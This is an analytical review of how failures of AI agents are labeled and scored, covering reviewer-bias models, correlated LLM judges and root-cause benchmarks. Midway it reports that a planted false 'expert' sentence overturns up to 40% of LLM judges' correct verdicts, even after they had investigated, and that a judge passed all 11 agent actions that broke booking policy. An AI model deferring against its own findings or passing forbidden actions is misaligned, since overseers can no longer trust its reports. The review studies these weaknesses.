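A company that only wants to know which of its agents is best may not need the right label for every incident. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents without assigning final labels. It estimates error tables much as Dawid and Skene do, then computes scores directly from the probabilities. An output that is 60% likely to be correct earns 0.6 points, with intermediate credit for partly correct work, and an agent's score is the average across its outputs.

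They call a ranking stable if it stays the same when only a random subset of the reviewers takes part. In simulations, where the truth is known, they compared their method with majority voting and with a version of Dawid–Skene that produces final labels. They also used real data sets, including MT-Bench, in which 65 people judged answers from six chatbots, and MSLR, in which two experts judged medical summaries from six systems.

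| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five labels per item: squared error (× 1,000) | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Simulation, 40% hostile reviewers: squared error (× 1,000) | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| Simulation, five labels per item: stability (1 is perfect) | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| MT-Bench: variation in ranks (lower is steadier) | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| MSLR: variation in ranks (lower is steadier) | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

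Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that recovering labels and ranking agents stably are different aims. They are clearly right in principle, since a method that always ranked agents alphabetically would be perfectly stable without recovering any labels. Their experiments support the point less firmly. In the simulations, Dawid–Skene was as stable as STABLEVAL and had smaller errors. STABLEVAL was more stable on MT-Bench, where reviewers were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers, but less stable on MSLR, which has only 39 summaries. They also say STABLEVAL was consistently more accurate than majority voting in the simulations, but with three labels per item, its error was 5.71, compared with 4.78 for majority voting.

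When STABLEVAL replaced majority voting on MT-Bench, all six chatbots kept their ranks, but one chatbot's score rose from 0.478 to 0.622. A company that picks the best agent could use either method, but if it requires a score of 0.6 before an agent may act alone, that chatbot would pass only under STABLEVAL.

### Four reviewers for every death

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, applied a related method, latent class analysis, to real reviews. This method also uses hidden groups of cases to explain the verdicts, but here it gives one error table for all reviewers together. A physician and a nurse summarized the record of each of the 480 patients who died in an Ottawa hospital over three months, and another physician combined the two summaries. Four physicians from a pool of 13 then rated how preventable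 each death was, from 0 to 100.

Four-fifths of the 1,920 ratings were zero, and only 2.6% were above 50. A single review had a reliability of 0.14, even lower than in the British and American reviews of hospital deaths. Kobewka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviews, but the usual formula for the reliability of an average gives 4 × 0.14 / (1 + 3 × 0.14) = 0.39.

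The analysis split the deaths into two groups. It put 91.6% in a group that reviewers almost always rated below 25. The other 8.4% had mixed ratings, with a reviewer rating these deaths 25 or less half the time and above 50 only a quarter of the time. At that rate, all four reviewers would rate about a third of these deaths at 50 or below (0.75⁴ = 0.32), and a majority vote would have missed most of the mixed group.

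People have to name the groups that the method finds. Kobewka and colleagues called the smaller group "possibly preventable" because they could not tell how many of its deaths better care would have prevented. The 8.4% corresponds to about 40 deaths, but only 31 deaths were more likely than not to belong to the group. Someone who labeled each death yes or no would therefore have counted about nine fewer than someone who added up the probabilities.

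Kobewka and colleagues also note that every reviewer knew the patient had died. They reason that hindsight bias would inflate the figure, so truly preventable deaths must be even rarer. That is plausible, but then the smaller group may include deaths that look preventable only in hindsight. The four reviewers of a death also read the same summary, so anything missing from it could have misled them all.

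### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Suppose three reviewers judge 100 incidents that all ended badly, and they all know how each one ended.

| Kind of incident | Number | Was the agent at fault? | Reviewers' usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a real mistake | 20 | Yes | At fault |
| A sound decision, but the danger looks obvious in hindsight | 30 | No | At fault |
| A sound decision and plain bad luck | 50 | No | Not at fault |

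Each reviewer also departs from the usual verdict in a random 10% of incidents. The algorithm's only input is the verdicts, which fall into two groups of 50. Given enough incidents like these, it will produce the following estimates.

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which the agent was at fault | 50% | 20% |
| Faults that a reviewer recognizes | 90% | 90% |
| Innocent incidents in which a reviewer blames the agent | 10% | 40% |

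The algorithm rates all three reviewers as reliable because it infers whichever hidden answer best explains their verdicts. Here, that answer is whether an incident looks bad in hindsight, which the reviewers do judge reliably. Ten more reviewers with the same bias would increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer.

If we add a fourth reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes, that reviewer has no hindsight bias but still makes random errors at the same 10% rate. Of the 50 incidents that the algorithm counts as faults, this reviewer blames the agent in 90% of the 20 real faults and 10% of the other 30, or 21 in all. The algorithm therefore estimates that the fourth reviewer misses 58% of faults, and it rates the only unbiased reviewer as the least accurate.

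Checking how well the model fits won't expose the error, because in this example the four reviewers' verdicts are independent within each of the algorithm's two groups, as the model requires. The verdicts would be identical if the agent had been at fault 50 times and the fourth reviewer were lenient.

### Information from outside the votes

Cases with known answers can settle the question. Suppose the company knows that the agent did nothing wrong in 25 incidents that ended badly. A reviewer who blames innocent agents 10% of the time would blame the agent in two or three of them, and one who does so 40% of the time would blame it in about ten. If the 10% estimate were right, the chance of ten or more accusations would be less than one in 10,000. The known cases have to include some that tempt reviewers to blame the agent, because biased reviewers would judge cases of plain bad luck correctly.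 Answers from experts who knew the outcome don't count as known, because the experts may share the bias.

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can serve the same purpose, but the analyst has to decide in advance to trust them over the others. In the example, they would blame the agent in 26 of the 100 incidents, while the other reviewers would blame it in 50. Running the algorithm on verdicts from only three reviewers who don't know the outcome would give the correct fault rate of 20%. These reviewers could still share other errors, such as believing a misleading log.

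Without either kind of evidence, an analyst can assume a range for the bias and report what follows from it. If reviewers miss a share α of faults and wrongly blame the agent in a share β of innocent incidents, then

fault rate = (share of incidents blamed on the agent − β) / (1 − α − β)

Here the reviewers blame the agent in 50% of incidents and α is 10%.

| Assumed β | Fault rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
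| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% |

An analyst who knows only that β lies between 10% and 40% should report a fault rate between 20% and 50%. That range may be too wide to decide whether the agent can be trusted, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind would not narrow it.

### Language models as extra reviewers

A company that can't afford more engineers could add language models to the panel. How much they contribute depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces noise only as much as

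n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene algorithm and weighted voting, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, so the models may have been right on some of the 51 items.

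Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but its 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

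Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three frontier models.

These results affect how far to trust the labels in *ReCast*, most of which came from the votes of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. All three models agreed on 51% of the failed runs, exactly two agreed on 23%, and the other 26% had no majority. If the models were equally accurate, erred independently and never picked the same wrong step, agreement on 51% would mean that each was right 80% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But then exactly two would have agreed on 38% of the runs, and all three would have differed on only 10%. Either some runs were much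 easier than others or the models shared errors, and the counts don't show which.

The three labeling models read each run in one go. In the same paper, three other models doing the same found the right step in only 21% to 33% of cases on a benchmark where researchers had planted the error and so knew the answer. The labeling models may be much better at this, but the description of the labeling mentions no test against known causes. Their labels contain useful information, because a method trained on them beat its competitors on Who&When's human labels.

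A model also stops being an extra reviewer if it sees someone else's verdict first. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the full record of an agent's run and tools to inspect the result. They then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the data set. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10%.

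In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated and reached the right conclusion, then gave the expert's verdict anyway. Both models also reversed themselves more often when they had investigated longer. On four of the five data sets, the false sentence was more effective at making judges fail good work than pass bad work, so a postmortem that blames the agent may be especially likely to sway them.

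A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut one judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut the helpful reversals, where an earlier verdict had led the judge to correct a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore object to simply hiding earlier verdicts. Their objection is reasonable for a judge that works alone, but a panel needs separate opinions, and a judge that has seen the engineers' finding partly repeats it.

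Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found the same problem without any appeal to an expert. Including information about an earlier attempt and its score lowered the ratings that seven of eight models gave. In a classification task from industry, showing a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of correct judgments to that label.

Asking the same model again adds even less. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents can change bookings and orders. A model judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. If a company treated the judge's two verdicts and the benchmark's scoring as three reviewers, the judge's verdict would be the majority in nearly every conversation. The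 Dawid–Skene algorithm, starting from that majority, would then rate the benchmark's scoring as the unreliable reviewer.

Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations and resolved their disagreements. The judge was much more lenient than they were. In an estimated 39.9% of all cases, it passed a conversation that people had failed, while in only 1.8% it failed one that people had passed. The people's labels were also an imperfect standard. Even after they met to agree on criteria, their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and only 0.31 on whether it had followed company policy.

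The most useful extra reviewer in Im's study was a simple rule that used different information. It checked whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. In the labeled sample, agents had made 11 forbidden changes, such as canceling a booking that the policy protected. The rule caught all 11, while the original judge passed them all, probably because the conversations ended smoothly. A stronger model still passed six. When it also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. The rule can't determine whether an expected change was the right one, and someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

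## Scoring against several acceptable causes

The Dawid–Skene algorithm and its relatives treat disagreement as error around one right answer. But when a failure has several real causes, as most accidents do, two reviewers can name different causes and both be right. At the online shop, one might write "broad permissions" and another "missing review". A scorer who kept only the first would mark an agent wrong for finding the second, so it would be better to accept both. But a third reviewer who blamed a power cut would be mistaken, so a scorer who keeps every answer will also keep some errors.

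### Three experts and every step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps every expert's answer. It contains 289 failed runs by teams of agents. People designed the teams in 169 of the runs, which average 33 steps, and software assembled them in the other 120, which average 8. Three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read every run and marked each step as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they also explained why it was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. A long run took an expert about half an hour.

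The table covers the steps that at least one expert marked as incorrect.

| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| One | 56.1% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| All three | 16.2% |

According to the paper, experts disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults them for starting with code, while another finds either approach acceptable. Some of the disagreement surely arises this way, but the shares don't show how much. When only one expert marked a step, the other two may have overlooked a mistake, or that expert may have misread a sound step. Oversights seem likely because the experts were asked to mark every repetition of the same mistake, in runs that often had dozens of steps.

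An expert who saw a colleague's mark might say "I missed that" or "I disagree", and only the second reflects a different view. Requiring unanimity, as Chen and colleagues did for TraceElephant, probably removes oversights, but it also removes real disagreements.

### Comparing two rankings

MP-Bench ranks the steps of each run by how many experts marked them. A model then reads the same run three times, and the steps are ranked again by how many of its three answers mark them. The benchmark compares the two rankings using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from search engine research that gives most weight to the top of the list.

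Suppose the shop's team of agents has a fourth member, a reporter, who doesn't check the website before telling the engineer that the cleanup went well.

| Step | Experts who mark it | Model's readings that mark it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner lists the tables | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Coder writes the script | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Operator runs the script | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Reporter announces success | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore ranks the coder first, the planner second and the operator third, and leaves out the reporter. Each step on its list earns as many points as experts marked it, divided by log₂(rank + 1). That divisor is 1 for the first place, 1.58 for the second, 2 for the third and 2.32 for the fourth. The model's total is then compared with the total for the experts' own order:

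Experts' order: 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 1/2.32 = 5.19

Model's order: 1/1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 3.89

nDCG = 3.89 / 5.19 = 0.75

A model that named only the planner would score 3 / 5.19 = 0.58. In the exponential version of nDCG, a step with n marks earns 2ⁿ − 1 points, so one, two and three marks earn 1, 3 and 7 points. Putting the planner second then lowers the score more, and the score in the example falls to 0.70.

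### Whether earlier benchmarks understated the models

The next table gives the main results, which count only the first five steps on each model's list. The long runs come from the teams that people designed.

| | Long runs, linear | Long runs, exponential | Short runs, linear | Short runs, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
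| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

According to In and colleagues, every model did much better than random. However, o3-mini scored slightly below the random ranking on short runs under the linear version. The researchers conclude that models had looked almost random on Who&When because that benchmark accepts only one step per run, not because the models lacked ability.

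The conclusion about Who&When is harder to accept because several things changed at once. The task in Who&When is to find the decisive error, while in MP-Bench it is to find every incorrect step, and noticing a mistake is probably easier than working out whether correcting it would have saved the run. MP-Bench also has different runs, labels from three experts, and a score that pools three attempts by the model. Its metric is also more lenient. Picking one step at random from a 33-step run gives about a 3% chance of an exact match, whereas a random ranking of the long runs scores 0.13 or 0.24.

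A fairer test would score the same model answers on the same runs twice, once against a single expert's labels and once against all three experts' labels. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The claim may still be partly right, since Ma and colleagues found independent reasons to doubt some of Who&When's labels. But the top score is only 0.58 on long runs, or 0.44 under the exponential version, so the models could also be making many real mistakes.

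Three experts also give only a coarse ranking. If 70% of all qualified experts would mark one step and 40% would mark another, three randomly chosen experts will tie the two steps or put them in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

Even a perfect measure of expert consensus would not measure how important an error is. Three experts might all mark a typo that the next agent corrects, while only one marks a subtle flaw in the plan. Developers who followed the paper's recommendation to start with the steps that all the experts marked would then start with the typo.

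Combining models improved the scores. The best trio reached 0.50 on long runs and a different trio reached 0.82 on short ones (exponential version), compared with 0.44 and 0.79 for the best single model. The paper attributes this to the models' different perspectives. But averaging would also improve the scores if the models made different mistakes, so the improvement doesn't show that the models identify several valid causes as the experts do.

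### Credit for a near miss

A scorer can also give partial credit for an answer that is close to the label. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for faults in telecom networks. Its 126 diagnosis tasks ask for the faulty device, the part of it that failed and a cause from a fixed list, and 60 of the tasks have more than one cause. The causes form a hierarchy, and a supplementary score gives credit for close answers.

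| Closest match between the answer and the true cause | Credit |
|---|---|
| Same cause | 1.0 |
| Same subtype | 0.8 |
| Same technical domain | 0.6 |
| Same broad family | 0.4 |
| None of these | 0 |

For example, a router that translates between internal and external addresses must have each interface set as internal or external. If the external interface has the wrong setting and the agent blames the internal one, it earns 0.6. If it blames a missing security rule, which belongs only to the same broad family of causes, it earns 0.4. When there are several causes, the scorer pairs the agent's answers with the true causes to give the highest total credit, then divides that total by the number of true causes.

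This raised the scores for naming causes by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across four agents. When the agents got a cause wrong, they usually weren't close. Giving similar credit for naming nearby or related devices raised the device scores by 9 to 17 points and swapped the second- and third-ranked agents.

Partial credit rewards similarity to the label, so it solves a different problem from accepting several causes. If the shop's label were "broad permissions", an agent that blamed a wrong password could earn credit for naming another access problem, even though the password was correct. An agent that correctly named the slow alert would earn nothing, because monitoring is a different branch of the hierarchy.

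### Causal paths

A label can also record how a failure spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present 500 failures that they caused deliberately in applications made up of many small services. They therefore know where each failure began, and they trace its path from there to the visible symptom. In one case listed on the data set's page, *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a hotel-booking application's failure began in two services, "geo" and "profile". The longest path in each case averages about 3.5 services, with a maximum of nine.

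The results for 11 models depend heavily on what counts as correct.

| What the agent had to do | Average success |
|---|---|
| Name exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% |
| Name at least one right cause | 76.0% |
| Name a right cause and connect it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

An agent that named only "geo" could succeed by the second and third standards but not by the first. Scores under the second and third standards differ by 14.5 points, so roughly one in five of the agents' partly right answers lacked a correct account of how the fault led to the symptom.

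Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, score the services on the path and the links between them separately. They use F1, which is twice the number of items that the agent's answer and the label share, divided by the total number of items in both. Suppose a fault spreads from a database to a price service, then to the checkout and finally to the website. An agent names all four services but thinks the database affected the checkout directly:

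True links: database → prices, prices → checkout, checkout → website

Agent's links: database → prices, database → checkout, checkout → website

F1 for services = 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1

F1 for links = 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67

Across the study's 5,000 runs, no combination of model and software averaged more than 0.67 for links, even in cases where it named the right source. The most accurate combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the source in 90% of cases, but an engineer who followed its account of a failure could still look in the wrong place for a way to contain the next one.

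The paths rest partly on judgment. Two reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions to accept or reject the paths that Lu and colleagues proposed (kappa 0.59). But it is easier for two people to approve someone else's diagram than to draw the same one independently, and the analysts of the Uber crash agreed on few of the links they drew.

An agent can also be right for good reasons without following the expected path. In CTBench, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, gave 60 exactly correct diagnoses, but in 47 of them it skipped at least one check on the experts' list. That list contains one route per task and requires the exact commands, so some of the 47 may be sound diagnoses reached by another route. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) acknowledges the same weakness in its benchmark of faulty data pipelines. It calls a correct answer unsupported if the agent inspected less than half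 of the accepted path, which happened in 18% of correct answers on average.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by accepting alternative sets of evidence and independent checks in any order. GPT-5 still reached the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on another. This is better evidence that agents often name the right cause without establishing it.

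### Keeping the score strict

Accepting more answers makes the test easier if the agent can name as many causes as it likes. Suppose an investigator's checklist contains ten possible causes for the shop outage, including the four real ones. The table compares three scores. The second, called intersection over union, is the number of real causes named, divided by the number of causes that are real, named or both. CTBench uses it for its main results. The third adds 1 point for each real cause named and subtracts ⅔ of a point for each false one, then divides the total by four.

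| Agent's answer | At least one real cause | Overlap | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause at random | 40% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three causes at random | 83% | 0.23 | 0 |
| All ten causes | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Two real causes and no false ones | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four real causes and no false ones | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows show averages. The first score is useless for long lists, and even the overlap score rates an agent that names every cause almost as high as one that correctly finds two. The penalty removes the advantage of guessing, since a random cause is real 40% of the time and a guess therefore scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × ⅔ = 0 on average. For other checklists, the penalty has to be the number of real causes divided by the number of false ones.

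CTBench's partial-credit score divides only by the number of true causes, so an agent could get full marks by listing every possible cause. nDCG also ignores false causes at the end of a list, so a model that ranked the right steps perfectly and then added 20 wrong ones would still score 1. MP-Bench limits this by counting only the first five steps in the list. Five steps are a small part of a 33-step run but more than half of an eight-step run, which helps explain why random rankings did so well on short runs.

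Penalizing an agent for naming causes that aren't on the list may penalize it for finding real ones. For every 100 marked steps in MP-Bench, the experts made 56.1 + 2 × 27.8 + 3 × 16.2 ≈ 160 marks. About 56 of these, or 35%, were on steps that only one expert had marked, so they would count as false causes if each expert's marks were scored against the other two experts'.

It therefore helps to score people the same way. A scorer leaves out one expert, treats the other two experts' marks as the reference, and scores that expert and the model against it. Repeating this for each expert and averaging the experts' scores gives a human baseline. In and colleagues report that pairs of experts disagreed on up to about 60% of the marked steps, but don't give such a baseline.

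Their shares are enough for a rough one. About 65% of an expert's marks have support from at least one of the other two. Adding up the three ways to leave out an expert, each expert also finds

(2 × 27.8 + 3 × 16.2) / (2 × 56.1 + 3 × 27.8 + 3 × 16.2) ≈ 43%

of the steps that the other two marked between them. Together, these give an F1 of about 0.52. A model with an F1 of 0.50 against the same pairs of experts would be almost as close to them as a third expert, although 0.50 sounds like a poor score. The nDCG results can't be compared with this figure because they use a different scale. A fair comparison would also give the model only one reading of each run, as each expert had.

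A human baseline can also show that a strict score is reasonable. CTBench counts a diagnosis as correct only if it names every cause and nothing else. Five experts, who divided the tasks among themselves, met this standard in 102 of 126 diagnoses (81%). Codex with GPT-5.5 met it in 47.6%. The experts' result suggests that at most about 19 points of the agent's shortfall come from faulty labels or tasks too hard for a single expert, which leaves a gap of 33 points between the agent and the experts.

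## Labels that rest on preserved evidence, injected faults or tested repairs

Even a list of acceptable causes comes from people who read the record after the failure. A company can rely less on their verdicts if it keeps the evidence as it stood when the failure happened, causes failures deliberately, or tests whether a proposed repair works.

### Evidence available at the time

Reviewers sometimes learn the cause of an outage days later, from a log that nobody had opened or an engineer who remembers a change. If the agent's evidence showed no sign of that cause, a company learns little about the agent's skill by marking its diagnosis wrong. Storing the evidence with the label lets reviewers check whether the evidence supports the label.

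Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRCA*, did this for 335 failures in a telecom database, a bank's system and an online market. An agent receives the system's telemetry (its measurements, logs and records of requests) and a half-hour window in which something failed. Depending on the task, it has to name the component that failed, the reason, the starting time or some combination.

The labels came from a series of public competitions, and some were wrong. Three engineers checked 412 of them against the telemetry and dropped 77, because the data were missing, showed no cause or didn't fit the label. One dropped label gave heavy disk reads as the cause, though the disk telemetry was normal at the time. The engineers initially disagreed on only eight of the 412.

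That is far better agreement than investigators usually reach, probably because the engineers had an easier task. They knew the label and checked whether the readings of the component it named became abnormal at the labeled time. They did not check the other components. They showed that the evidence fits the label, but someone who started from the telemetry alone might have found that it fit another cause equally well.

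Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, examined how many of an agent's errors on OpenRCA come from missing evidence. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 70 failures of the online market. For each wrong part of an answer, they gave the same model the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. They called the error a reasoning gap if the model found a chain and data ambiguity if it didn't.

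| Part of the answer | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Starting time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 130 errors (8%) were cases of data ambiguity. In one reasoning gap, the agent noticed that a shipping service was reading a great deal from disk, but dismissed it because its trouble had begun later than the checkout service's. The agent blamed the checkout service, but the labeled cause was the shipping service, which had read about 155 times as much data.

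Gopal and Krishnan note that the share of ambiguous errors is a lower bound, because a model that knows the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not single out. Suppose a failing disk and a memory shortage would leave the same readings. The model will find a chain to whichever cause it is given. Fischhoff's students did something similar when they read that the British, or the Gurkas, had won. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the model wrong answers and counting how often it finds a chain to them.

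Two engineers also judged a sample of 30 errors, including all ten ambiguous ones, and their kappa was 0.63. Of the ambiguous errors that each engineer reached a decision on, one confirmed all nine and the other confirmed five of eight. People evidently disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient as well as about the cause. Both engineers saw the correct answers, so their judgments may be too generous in the same way as the model's.

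Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* criticizes OpenRCA for gaps in its evidence. Traversal has an interest in this criticism because it sells an AI investigator and helped build a rival benchmark. The audit suggests that such gaps explain a minority of the errors on the online market, though nobody yet knows how large.

### Choosing what to preserve

Monitoring data usually expire, so someone has to decide what to keep. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes what Datadog, a monitoring software company, keeps to evaluate its own investigating agent. Each label consists of a root cause and a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. The agent can query the snapshot but never sees the root cause.

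Datadog's first snapshots held only signals connected to the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Datadog then added distractions, such as components from the same team or with a similar name. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, and the number of labels fell by 35% because Datadog had to discard many of the old ones.

The choice of evidence for a snapshot can therefore reintroduce hindsight. Datadog still picks the additional components by looking for ones related to the labeled cause. If the label is wrong, the snapshot may lack evidence for the true cause, in which case even an excellent agent could not identify that cause from the snapshot.

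The agent also helps write the labels. When a customer comments on one of its investigations, the agent combines the comment with its own findings and proposes a root cause. People review the proposals with low confidence scores. Datadog also compared the agent's proposals with human judges' views, which should catch many mistakes. But if the agent misreads a signal the same way when it writes a label and when it is tested, the mistake will count as a correct answer.

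### When "cannot be determined" is correct

Xu and colleagues dropped failures whose telemetry didn't support the label, which also removed the cases in which an agent should decline to name a cause. An agent on call will still encounter such cases. The annotators of Who&When encountered them too, and their guidelines required them to name a responsible agent anyway.

"Cannot be determined" should count as correct if nothing the agent could have looked up would have distinguished between the remaining possible causes. An agent that never opened a decisive log should get no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. To find out which cases qualify, a company can give the full snapshot to several engineers who don't know the answer. If they name different causes, or none, and can't point to evidence that establishes the cause, the case probably qualifies.

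Suppose the evidence identifies the cause in 80 of 100 incidents, and the labels for the other 20 come from information found later. One agent always names a cause. It is right in 60 of the 80 clear incidents and matches five of the other 20 labels by luck. A more careful agent is right in 58 of the 80. It declines to name a cause in 16 of the other 20 and matches one label by luck in the remaining four.

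| Agent | Score against the labels | Score when "cannot be determined" is the right answer in the 20 unclear incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Always names a cause | 65% | 60% |
| Declines when the evidence is unclear | 59% | 74% |
| Never names a cause | 0% | 20% |

The second score ranks the careful agent first. It gives no credit for lucky guesses, because an engineer can't rely on the agent to repeat them. A company should still report the clear and unclear incidents separately, or an agent could raise its score just by declining more often.

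Evidence can also narrow the possible causes without identifying a single one. If the logs could not show whether a bug or capacity scaling had stalled the responses on Kiro's servers, the triage agent was right to name both, and a scorer should mark its answer correct whichever cause the engineers found later.

Scoring on preserved evidence removes the unfair advantage of reviewers who know more than the agent did, but it does not correct wrong labels or add causes that reviewers left out.

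### Causing the fault on purpose

Testers who cause a failure themselves know what they changed, so they don't have to infer the cause. For Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues caused 754 failures of 57 types in two test applications. Before each failure, they restored the application and confirmed that it worked. After making the change, they checked that the fault was active and had produced the expected symptoms.

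The checks are necessary because modern systems often repair themselves. For example, if testers stop one server from accepting new work, the platform may start the program on another server, and nothing fails. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because the faults produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. They then recorded what the diagnostic tools returned during each failure so that every agent could investigate the same incident, since in a live test the same fault may do more damage in one agent's run than in another's.

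Injecting faults largely removes hindsight and disagreement from the label, but the injected faults may differ from the failures a company has. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gets more variety by drawing on nine systems, including a bank and a telecom system, but all of its faults came from injection tools, competition organizers or drills.

The way testers inject faults can also affect which agent does well. The failures in OpenRCA's online market were injected too, and Gopal and Krishnan found that the median gap between faults was 26.6 minutes, so many half-hour windows overlap with the previous fault. When they removed a rule telling their agent to prefer the component that showed trouble first, it solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11. They suspect that the rule had led the agent to pick components still showing effects of the previous fault, but they haven't tested this. If they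 are right, developers who tune an agent on this benchmark will train it to discount the earliest sign of trouble, which could make it less accurate at a company whose outages are weeks apart.

### Tests in which nothing is wrong

For *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues ran an online shop with 19 services for six days and built 1,079 tasks from it. Some tasks contain several overlapping faults. Others are controls with no injected fault, where the agent should conclude that there is no incident.

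Tests need controls because an agent that names a cause even when nothing is wrong can score well without them. Suppose that half of 100 alarms are false. An agent names a cause for all 50 real incidents and gets 40 right, but it also names a cause for 30 of the false alarms. A test without the false alarms would score it at 80%. With them included, only 40 of its 80 diagnoses are correct, so an engineer who acted on them would investigate a wrong or nonexistent cause half the time.

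Even a control label rests on the assumption that a system has no fault if the testers injected none. But a live system can develop a fault of its own, and an agent that found one would be marked wrong unless somebody checked.

On ORCA-Bench, the best of five models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty and in 10% when the report was as vague as "users are reporting site issues". The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations. Traversal, which helped develop the benchmark, benefits if general models look unready for this work. But disputed labels are unlikely to explain much of these low scores, because the testers knew which faults they had injected and experienced engineers checked the answers.

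### Why one injected fault means one cause

An injection test usually starts from a working system and changes one thing. Everything already in the system then counts as background, including weaknesses without which the change would have done no harm.

Suppose a tester builds a copy of the online shop with broad permissions, no review of the agent's work and a slow alert. The tester then has the agent run its faulty script and labels the cause "faulty change". A second tester starts with a copy in which the agent already runs the same script every afternoon, but narrow permissions stop it from deleting anything. This tester broadens the permissions and labels the cause "broad permissions". When the price table disappears, both copies have the same four weaknesses. Each label correctly records what the tester changed, but a scorer who uses either one will reject the answer that is correct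 in the other test.

Each label in Cloud-OpsBench consists of one faulty component and one fault type. The scoring of ITBench-AA, another benchmark for diagnosing incidents, takes this assumption of a single cause further. According to its description on Hugging Face, an agent loses points if it names the correct root cause but adds a mechanism further upstream, such as the program that injected the fault, even though that program did set off the failure in the test. Excluding the program is practical because it wouldn't be the cause of a company's outages, but the rule also discourages agents from reporting real contributing causes.

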